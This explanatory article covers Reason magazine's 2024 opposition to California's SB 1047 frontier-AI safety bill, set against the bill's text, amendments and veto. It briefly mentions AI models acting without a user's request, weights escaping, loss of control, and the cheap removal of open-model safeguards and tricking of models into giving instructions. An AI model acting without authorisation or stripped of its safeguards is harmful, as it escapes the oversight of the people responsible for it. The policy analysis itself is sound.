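# Reason Magazine's Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047 in 2024

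## The bill and what Reason published about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Reason, a libertarian magazine, ran several articles against the bill. The magazine's writers argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that developers would stop releasing models openly as a result.

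The bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Jenn Brice (2024) wrote in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, a report for Fortune, that it would have set a de facto national standard because no federal law covered the same ground, and that the prospect of its passage set off an intense lobbying campaign. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, equally prominent researchers, opposed it, as did OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Scott Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the dispute as part of a wider argument about the role of government, particularly state governments, in AI.

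### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million, as estimated by the developer from average cloud prices. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation. Wiener intended the bill for models more powerful than any then known to exist.

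A second threshold applied to fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to change or specialise what it does. For example, a firm can train a general model further on tax documents so that it answers questions about tax law, at a small fraction of the original cost. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties.

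The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies of a covered model, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with a lesser amount of fine-tuning. The original developer's duties extended to the risks of these derivatives, and most of the argument over the bill stems from this. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies counts a copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude almost all of them. This is probably a drafting error. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the more natural reading, that a fine-tuned model remains a derivative until it passes the thresholds.

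Derivatives matter most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer then has no practical way to recall the copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many start-ups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own from scratch. Reason's writers call these models "open-source", a loose label that one of the pieces against the bill also applies to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released.

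### What developers would have had to do

The bill existed to prevent "critical harm", and it defined four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties as the result;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
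- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition excluded some cases, such as harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Finally, it had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's central document. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test whether the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests allowed for later modifications by other people, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for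 an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

Developers also could not make a covered model or a derivative available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. These provisions held developers to a standard of reasonable care, which means acting as a sensible person would in the circumstances. Californian law already used a similar standard. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that under the state's Civil Code people are responsible for injuries that follow from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The bill's supporters and critics disagreed about how much it added to this existing liability.

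The bill also required the developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Examples included the theft or escape of the model's weights, a model acting without a user's request, and the failure of controls meant to limit modification of the model.

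The attorney general could enforce the bill by bringing a civil action. On Mowshowitz's reading, a developer that failed to take reasonable care faced a fine only if the failure caused or materially enabled a critical harm; otherwise, the attorney general could ask only for a court order. The bill also protected employees who reported violations and required operators of large computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the thresholds. A separate part of the bill would have started work on CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research.

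### Passage and veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill then moved to the lower house, where the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it on 18 June. The committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control over AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee's amendments added the audits, initially set to start in 2028, and removed an exemption for models that a developer had certified as posing little danger.

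Wiener made larger changes in mid-August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces successive digests of the bill, which show the main ones. The earlier version would have required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The amendments dropped the planned office, replaced the certification with an ordinary statement to the attorney general, and moved the start of audits up to 2026. They also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe had happened. Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the changes were in large part meant to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor while the state had a large budget deficit.

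The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the new text 30–9 the next day. (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, but the roll call at FastDemocracy lists 48 members in favour.) Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

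### Reason and its articles

Reason is a magazine that has appeared since 1968. It takes a libertarian position on most questions and consistently emphasizes free markets and civil liberties. Its publisher is the Reason Foundation, a non-profit think tank with a separate website. The magazine publishes journalism and opinion for general readers, often in a combative tone, while the foundation's policy analysts write research and commentary for legislators and officials. Both opposed SB 1047 in 2024, the magazine in three articles and the foundation in a commentary.

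None of the magazine's articles on the bill was an editorial in Reason's own name, so "Reason's opposition" means the shared opposition of the three contributors who wrote them. Two of the three had employers with a stake in the outcome.

The bill changed so much during the year that an objection can be accurate for one version and wrong for the next. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* responds to the earliest version. The commentary describes fines of 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and says regulators could order a model deleted. It also describes a definition that covered models with similar "capabilities" as well as those meeting the computing threshold, and a choice for developers between certifying a model themselves and following a nine-step process with the Frontier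 Model Division. These details match the bill as it stood in the spring, before the June committee hearing. The commentary is the mildest in tone of the four pieces. It calls the bill's intent "commendable" and asks legislators to work with developers on a more balanced measure.

While the bill was still pending, Reason published Brian Chau's article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, with the subheading that the bill "could have unintended consequences that reach far beyond California". As the headline indicates, Chau thought that fear of an AI apocalypse lay behind the bill. He was writing as a campaigner, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong. He was executive director of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, as Reason noted beside his name. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade association Chamber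 of Progress, lists the group among the bill's opponents, along with the venture capital firm a16z and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, used much harsher language than the article. It urged readers to block the bill and described the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that co-sponsored it, as "an extremist organization".

*California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* was Reason's fullest treatment of the open-weight question. It appeared in August, in the weeks before the Assembly vote of 28 August, which it mentions as due "this month". The article describes the bill as it stood before the mid-August amendments, with certification under penalty of perjury, audits from 2028, and a definition of open-source models that is not in the final text's definitions. It therefore either came out just before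 the bill's largest revision or did not take account of it. It also relies more on outside sources than Reason's other articles on the bill, quoting Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, along with Fei-Fei Li and a group of university researchers who feared for their access to open models.

The last of the three, Reason's *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*, appeared after the bill had passed and before the veto, so in late August or September. Its headline is general, but the whole article is about SB 1047, which it says "sits on the governor's desk". It reprints a column from The Orange County Register, a southern California newspaper. The columnist discloses that his employer, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had signed a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. He is very probably Steven Greenhut. *Newsom Goes Easy on AI*, an article Greenhut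 wrote for The American Spectator, identifies him as R Street's Western region director.

This is the only one of the four pieces to address the version of the bill that reached Newsom. The columnist credits lawmakers with removing "some troubling provisions" but still opposes the bill. He objects less to particular clauses than to the idea that legislators could understand AI well enough to regulate it. R Street Institute's *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, the think tank's own copy of the column, supports this with a quotation that the Reason version lacks. Jim Wood, a Democratic member of the Assembly, said before voting for the bill, "I'll admit I don't know a lot about AI".

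## Reason's case against the bill

Reason made most of its case in the August article *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. It argued that SB 1047 would make releasing open-weight models so risky that developers would stop, though it did not claim that the bill banned them.

### From liability to closed models

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over them, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off the customers responsible.

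SB 1047 would still have made the original developer responsible for harm done with copies and other derivatives of its model. Reason's writer thought a developer would need "superhuman foresight" about what bad actors might do in order to comply. Chau gave an example in his newsletter, From the New World. Suppose an AI model writes a simple introductory email, and a criminal adds a link to malware and sends it. The model has worked as intended, but on Chau's reading, its developer could still be liable because the criminal combined the model with malicious software.

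Developers can often accept liability if they know which precautions will protect them, but the August article said the bill offered "no concrete guidance" on which features or guardrails would be enough. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, explained in a letter to Wiener that the bill relied on voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Developers also had no standardised tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. A company could therefore do its best to comply and still not know whether it had done enough.

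Reason's writer concluded that developers would probably keep their models closed "rather than risk getting sued". The incentive may be even stronger than the article suggests. A company that sells access to a model earns money from its users, which helps cover its legal risk. If it gives the weights away, it takes on the risk of every copy and earns little or nothing directly from them. Even a small chance of a very large judgment could then deter a release.

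Much of the harm would fall on people who had never trained a large model. Lofgren noted that smaller companies can work with advanced models only because bigger companies have made them available. If the bigger companies stopped, start-ups would lose the models they build on and university researchers would lose the ones they study. Exempting small developers from the bill would not have met this objection, because a start-up with no obligations under the bill could still depend on a company that had them.

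The weak point is the prediction about how developers would behave. The August article does not name a developer that had said it would stop releasing models because of the bill. Lofgren's letter comes closest to a precedent, mentioning that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of the rules there. This shows that a large developer will withhold a model from a market whose rules it dislikes, but it is only indirect evidence about SB 1047 because the European rules were different.

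### Reporting duties and "critical harms"

The August article also objected to the bill's paperwork. In the version it describes, developers would have had to set out the specific tests they used to prevent critical harm, and the results. Every year, they would have had to review their policies and safeguards and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would also have had to report each safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2028, use an outside auditor.

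Reason's writer thought these duties were especially unfair because they concerned harms that developers "neither intended nor caused". A company would have to give the state formal assurances about its safeguards against the actions of strangers. Chau took the perjury provision even more seriously, writing in his newsletter that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". He cited a California Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that widening the scope of felony perjury would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration.

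The writer's other complaint was about the term "critical harms", which the article calls "a vague catch-all". The writer argued that courts could read it broadly and hold developers liable unless they had built "innumerable, undefined guardrails" into their models. The writer concluded that even developers who tried to comply in good faith might face liability. The objection applies best to the last item in the bill's definition, other grave harms of comparable severity, since the items on weapons and cyberattacks are fairly specific.

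### The witnesses and the federal reports

The August article relies on three sets of critics for its prediction. Lofgren, the most direct of them, argued in her letter that the bill held the original developer liable for misuse "downstream", and that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". She also objected to the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", though Reason did not quote this objection. She wrote that no entrepreneur would want to build a product around an AI system that its developer could turn off at any time. She allowed that the dangers of open release might justify this precaution, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

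Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in Fortune. Reason quoted her warning that the bill would "shackle open-source development" by making developers "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate", but left out her explanation that they would hesitate because the programs they built on might be deleted. Li (2024) was talking about the kill switch, whereas Reason's article is mainly about liability. She objected to liability separately, writing that no developer can predict every use of a model. Her op-ed therefore supports Reason's conclusion and adds a second way the bill could harm open development, since other people might be afraid to build on large companies' models even if those companies kept releasing them.

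Li also worried about universities. Academic models were well below the bill's threshold, but she wanted far more public investment in AI research, and enough of it could have brought universities under the bill too. In the meantime, their students needed open-weight models to study.

The third set of critics was students and faculty from the University of California, joined by researchers from more than 20 other institutions. They feared that the bill would chill open releases "to the detriment of our research". CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, which itself opposed the bill, reported that the signers also called the forecasting of AI risk "unscientific" and thought the bill's near-term exemptions for open-weight models insufficient. They described a somewhat milder outcome than Lofgren did. In the passage Reason quoted, they expected developers to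 "release their models under licenses", which suggests restricted access more than no access.

Reason's writer then contrasted California with the federal government, citing two documents from that summer. One was a report on open model weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In announcing it on 30 July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government "refrain from immediately restricting" the availability of weights for the largest systems and, in the same sentence, that it develop new ways to monitor the risks. The August article left out the second recommendation. A fact sheet NTIA issued that day also limited the advice to "currently available systems". The report is therefore good evidence that federal officials saw no case for restrictions in mid-2024, but weaker evidence about the more powerful models Wiener had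 in mind.

The other document was a blog post from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which concluded that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. The commission's chair, Lina Khan, similarly said at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that such models could lower the barriers for new companies (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*). The post also covered risks, according to *FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Jung, 2024), remarks to the commission by a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that later signed a letter against SB 1047. Both federal documents support Reason's premise that open models are worth having. The article relies on Lofgren, Li and the university researchers for its claim that the bill would drive those models out.

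### Doomsday and the limits of lawmakers' knowledge

Reason's other two articles focused more on the people behind the bill. The headline of Chau's article called the bill "doomsday-driven", and he argued the point about motive more fully in his newsletter. He wrote there that the Center for AI Safety, the bill's co-sponsor, believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction, and that the bill was "consequently" designed to harm the research itself instead of targeting malicious use. This inference is weak because a sponsor's beliefs may explain why a bill exists, but only its text can show what it would do. Most of Chau's other objections do not depend on his claim about motive.

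Chau's warning in the magazine that the bill could affect the entire nation fits the argument about open models, because published weights are available in every state. If a developer chose not to release a model because of California law, researchers in Texas or Ohio would go without it too.

The Reason column *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI* is about what the columnist calls politicians' "overall lack of humility", meaning their failure to see the limits of what government can do. It says little about open models. The columnist recalled testifying in another state about a bill on vaping devices, where the lawmakers passed examples around and looked at them in bewilderment. Vaping devices are simple, while AI models are among the most complex technologies in existence. He doubted that state regulators would do any better than legislators. If they understood AI as well as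 its designers do, he wrote, "they'd be start-up billionaires living in Mountain View".

He also thought the danger was imaginary. The column quotes a letter from eight groups, his employer among them, which called the harms in the bill "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. He thought the costs, by contrast, were plain. The rules would be hardest on start-ups without lawyers and compliance staff, and AI companies could easily move to Austin or Seattle. He ended by citing Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank. Rinehart wrote that the whole bill assumed advanced models would pose a threat, which was "highly contested", and that if they were dangerous, the federal government should regulate them rather than California.

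### The Reason Foundation's commentary

The foundation's analysts first argued on moral grounds that responsibility for harm should lie with "the individuals who intentionally misuse the AI", not with the developers who made the tool. They gave the example of an AI system for steering drones, which terrorists could adapt to deliver weapons. A hacker could also use a system built to improve computer networks to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In both examples, the developer acted in good faith and could not have foreseen the crime. The analysts accepted that creators of "flawed tools" commonly bear legal responsibility for the resulting harm. Their objection was therefore to liability for the misuse of a sound product, and it depends largely on whether a model that can be misused in these ways counts as flawed.

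The commentary is more specific than the magazine about penalties. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fines of 10 and then 30 percent would be $10 million and $30 million. An order to delete a model would destroy years of work and, for a small company, perhaps the business. Reason Foundation's analysts also feared that officials would decide arbitrarily which mistakes were honest and which were perjury, with up to four years in jail for developers they disbelieved.

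The analysts' most technical objection was to the shutdown duty. Developers who did not self-certify would have had to complete a process with the Frontier Model Division, which included setting up a way to quickly shut down the model and all its copies and derivatives. The analysts called this "technically impossible" except for local models and tightly controlled deployments. If they read the requirement correctly, no open-weight developer could have completed the process.

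The bill also required developers to meet all existing standards from NIST, the state, academia and other bodies before training began. The analysts thought this could make sense for a product already on the market, but not for a model that did not exist yet. They also thought the clause on similar "capabilities" would extend the bill to far more companies than Wiener intended. As computing became cheaper, almost any future model might qualify.

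### The principles behind the case

Better drafting could have addressed some of these objections, but others come from libertarian principles that would count against almost any bill of this kind.

One principle is individual responsibility, the idea that the law should punish the person who does the harm. The foundation's analysts said so directly. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the letter that the columnist quoted, makes the same argument. Its signers acknowledged that lawmakers had amended the bill in good faith, but said it still had a fundamental problem because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that held bad actors directly responsible.

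Distrust of what regulators can know is clearest in the column. Libertarians often take a version of this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. The columnist makes a cruder argument, mainly doubting that officials are clever enough. The August article's complaint about missing guidance is closer to Hayek's argument: if nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a legislature cannot usefully order developers to adopt them.

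Reason's contributors also feared that regulation would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. An audit or a safety protocol costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it burdens the small company more. The foundation's analysts warned that the bill could end up "further consolidating power among a few large corporations". Chau predicted in his newsletter that it would "permanently entrench" the largest AI companies, partly because the computing threshold would catch more developers each year as models grew. He expected the threshold to cover at least one model within a year and a wide range of models in roughly four.

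The witnesses in the August article agreed with Reason about what the bill would do to open models, but they did not share all of these principles and wanted much more from government than Reason did. Li called legislation "critical to the safe and effective advancement of AI" and wanted more public spending on AI. Lofgren criticised SB 1047 for largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and job losses, and she supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing.

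## How the case compares with the bill's text and amendments

SB 1047 kept changing while Reason's contributors were writing about it. Some of their objections fit the July version much better than the version that reached Newsom, and others fit neither version.

The August article cites a federal report from 30 July, and the clauses it quotes are all in the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024. According to FastDemocracy's history of the bill, an Assembly committee approved it with further amendments on 15 August, and the amended text followed on 19 August. The article therefore very probably came out before anyone could read the new version.

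In the August article, the writer noted that the bill's proponents "tout" earlier amendments made in response to the open-source community, then turned to the critics without describing any of those changes. At least two were relevant. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a think-tank commentary that mostly sided with the bill's supporters, noted that under the May version a company could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The July text set a limit on this. It also limited the shutdown duty, a change Brookings dated to 20 June.

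Reason's later column acknowledged that lawmakers had removed some provisions but did not name them. The most detailed response from a Reason contributor to the mid-August amendments was in Chau's own newsletter.

### Who the bill covered

The $100 million minimum was already in the July text, but the August article leaves it out. A reader could easily conclude that the duties applied to anyone who published a model.

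The article also overstates the bill's focus on open-source developers. The writer took the phrase about making a model available for public use to mean open-sourcing it, but it applies equally to a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. The article quotes the bill's definition of an open-source model, but that definition did not affect developers' duties. The July text used it for an advisory committee, whose tasks included advising on tax credits for open-source developers of models the bill did not cover.

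The bill's original text better supported the Reason Foundation's concern about models with similar "capabilities". Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an early critique by the policy writer Dean Ball, quotes the original definition, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as those. By July the bill no longer included this wording.

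The $100 million minimum also reversed the foundation's argument about cheaper computing. Falling prices bring more companies under a law that counts only operations, but they take companies out if a model must also cost at least $100 million to train. Zvi Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027, after which the cost would decide whether the bill applied. Chau's prediction that the bill would cover a wide range of models within about four years could still have come true, but only if many more companies spent at least $100 million on training.

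Fine-tuning was a real gap in the July text. A company became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have changed that number, in principle setting it low enough to cover small firms. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, and Nathan Calvin stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change this minimum. Calvin had an interest in presenting the amendments favorably because he was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is affiliated with the bill's co-sponsor. The final text supports him on this point, however.

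Very few start-ups would therefore have had duties of their own, though they could still have lost the open models they build on.

### Copies, modifications and the shutdown duty

The July text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a developer apparently did not need to be able to stop copies others had downloaded. But the words "a covered model" were not limited to models the developer controlled, and Brookings accepted that this could have confused people. The August amendments added that limit. Wiener told a reporter for MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) that developers would have to shut down only models in their possession.

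The objection that open-weight developers could not comply with the shutdown duty is therefore wrong about the final bill. It may also have been wrong about earlier versions, which Brookings wrote had "unambiguously required developer control of the model". If so, the foundation's analysts misread the clause when they called it technically impossible. Lofgren's concern about entrepreneurs is also weak for open-weight models, because a start-up that had downloaded the weights would control its own copy. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, saw the limit as a concession to open models and a possible danger, since nobody could recall a harmful model once it had spread.

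The foundation also overstated the power to delete models. It said state regulators had this power, but in both the July text and the wording it replaced, only a court could order deletion, and only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final version dropped the mention of deletion but let a court grant any relief it thought appropriate.

Reason's central objection, that developers would be responsible for other people's modifications, still applied after the amendments. The bill's final text required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause or materially enable a critical harm. Wiener told MLex that developers were not responsible if someone turned an open-source model into what was effectively a different one, but this was true only of very expensive changes. The original developer remained responsible for the risks of cheap changes,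 such as removing a model's safeguards, which someone who wants to misuse it is more likely to make.

The amendments narrowed the harms the bill covered. The July version covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", while the final text covered those it "caused or materially enabled". The final text also excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who alters a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because access to its model made no difference.

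Chau's example of the harmless email with malware attached was already weak in July. By then, the bill's text excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause that harm. The harm also had to reach the scale of a disaster.

### "Critical harm" and reasonable care

The August article lists the bill's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks, then says that the bill "further" requires developers to prevent "critical harms", as if these were an additional and undefined category. But the bill's definition of critical harm included the weapons and cyberattacks. Only the last item in the definition was open-ended, and courts usually interpret a general item at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. A judge would probably have looked for something close to mass casualties or $500 million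 in damage, which would have left some room for argument, but much less than the article suggests.

Ball gave a better example of vagueness in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. The definition included cyberattacks for which a model gave "precise instructions", and Ball pointed out that users could trick nearly all current models into giving instructions of some kind. A court would have to decide how precise the instructions had to be. One of the August amendments made this a little harder for developers. The July text excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, while the final text excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. Calvin explained that the exclusion would no longer cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable weapon design.

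The standard of care became easier to meet as the bill progressed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, an early version of SB 1047, required developers certifying their own models to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Brookings thought reasonable assurance was probably stricter but less predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

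Neither standard required the "superhuman foresight" described in the August article. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person can recover damages from someone who owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen and weigh the risk against the burden of preventing it. A developer has a good defence if it tested its model properly and missed something that no competent tester would have found.

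Reason's complaint about missing guidance is harder to dismiss. The bill left developers to design their own protocols, which Brookings counted as a strength because they could adapt as the technology changed. The final text listed four factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. But these were "relevant but not conclusive", so even a company with an excellent protocol could not be sure of winning in court. Ball was right about this uncertainty, but he went too far in fearing that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. The state would still have had to prove a violation.

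Mowshowitz argued that existing law already created most of this risk. If a company failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed, he wrote, it would face lawsuits and was "probably going to lose big". Chau's newsletter, From the New World, also cited companies' existing liability, but its *Need to Know*, published after the veto, argued that this made a new rule unnecessary. But the more liability developers already faced, the less SB 1047 could have added to their fear of releasing open models.

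It is uncertain how much SB 1047 would have added to existing law. Mowshowitz may have been too confident about existing law, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. SB 1047 would have made it harder for developers to use that defence by expressly covering harms that a model materially enabled. It would also have voided contract terms that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users, so a developer could not have relied on its licence to avoid this liability. This matters for open releases, since Ball considered broad liability waivers important to the success of open-source software.

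### Perjury, audits and the Frontier Model Division

Reason's contributors were right that the July text required certification under penalty of perjury. A senior officer had to sign a certification every year, and another was due within 30 days of a model's first release. But they exaggerated the danger. Brookings explained that a perjury conviction in California requires proof that a person willfully stated something they knew to be false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener wrote to the bill's opponents. Chau's claim that developers would go to jail for failing to predict how people used their models was therefore wrong even about the version with the perjury clause. Brookings did acknowledge a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

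The mid-August amendments removed the clause, and Calvin wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, responded with *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved" in this respect but complained that it still fined researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". An individual or small company would almost never have trained a model costing more than $100 million. The larger financial risk was damages, which the bill did not cap.

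The amendments also limited fines. The July version allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's training cost for any violation by a developer from 2026 onwards, even if nobody suffered harm. The final text allowed these fines only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These conditions are easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm, so the clause was somewhat broader than Mowshowitz's summary of it. Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue until a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text still let the attorney general seek a court order against a violation before then.

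The amendments strengthened Reason's complaint about paperwork. The final bill kept the annual reviews and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also moved the audits earlier, made the rules for auditors binding, and required companies to publish redacted audit reports as well as protocols. One change helped developers. The July text required them to specify, before training, which tests and results would be sufficient. The final text still required a testing procedure at that stage, but let developers record the specific tests later, before release.

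Chau's newsletter wrongly claimed that Wiener had simply renamed the Frontier Model Division the "Board of Frontier Models", so that the division was "eliminated in name only". The July text already included both bodies, with a five-member board supervising the division. This arrangement dates from the June amendments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from that month. The August changes abolished the division, enlarged the board to nine members, and gave the division's main remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

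The amendments removed several of the division's powers, including collecting fees from developers, reviewing their certifications and drafting model jury instructions. But state officials would still have updated the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and regulated audits. Ball, who also thought the division survived "in all but name", made the more careful argument that official guidance would probably become binding in practice. Ignoring it would have been risky for a company that might later have to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

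### An illustration: one model and four possible attacks

Suppose a company spends $150 million training an open-weight model, using more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A second company spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy, and a third spends $12 million fine-tuning another. A criminal then uses one of the three models in a cyberattack on the electricity grid that causes $600 million in damage. Under the final text, which company would be responsible for the attack depends on which model the criminal used.

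| Model used in the attack | Company that would answer under SB 1047 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | Original developer | The copy is a covered model derivative |
| $2 million fine-tune | Original developer, on the natural reading | The fine-tuning cost less than $10 million |
| $12 million fine-tune with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | Original developer | The cost is high enough, but the computing is not |
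| $12 million fine-tune with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The company that fine-tuned it | The result is a new covered model |

The second row holds only if one disregards the apparent drafting error in the clause on fine-tuned copies. The last two rows depend on the price of computing. A company could buy 3 × 10^25 operations for $12 million only if 10^26 operations cost $40 million or less. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the third company would have to spend $30 million before it took over responsibility. The $10 million figure that supporters often quoted was therefore the minimum cost of becoming a developer, and the real cost could be much higher.

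Even in the last row, the original developer would still have some duties. Its safety protocol would have to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that could cause a critical harm.

No company in the table would be automatically liable. The attorney general would have to show that the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions that an ordinary person could not reasonably find elsewhere, that the developer's release materially enabled the damage, and that the developer violated the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care. The original developer would then face a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages that might be far larger. The criminal would remain liable under other laws, as would the company behind the $2 million fine-tune if it had been negligent.

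Reason was right that a developer could be held liable for an attack that a stranger carried out with a model another company had altered. Its articles left out how much the state would have had to prove first.

### Whether open developers can take precautions

An open-weight developer's liability would have depended heavily on what a court could reasonably expect it to do before release. Brookings noted that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that a developer who released a dangerous model with only those safeguards had not taken reasonable care. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder to that extent, unless existing law already did.

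Some developers of open models remained worried after the August amendments. Ben Brooks (2024) warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might unintentionally suppress open releases. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he knew the business but also had a stake in the outcome.

A developer could also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This precaution would not depend on controlling the model after release.

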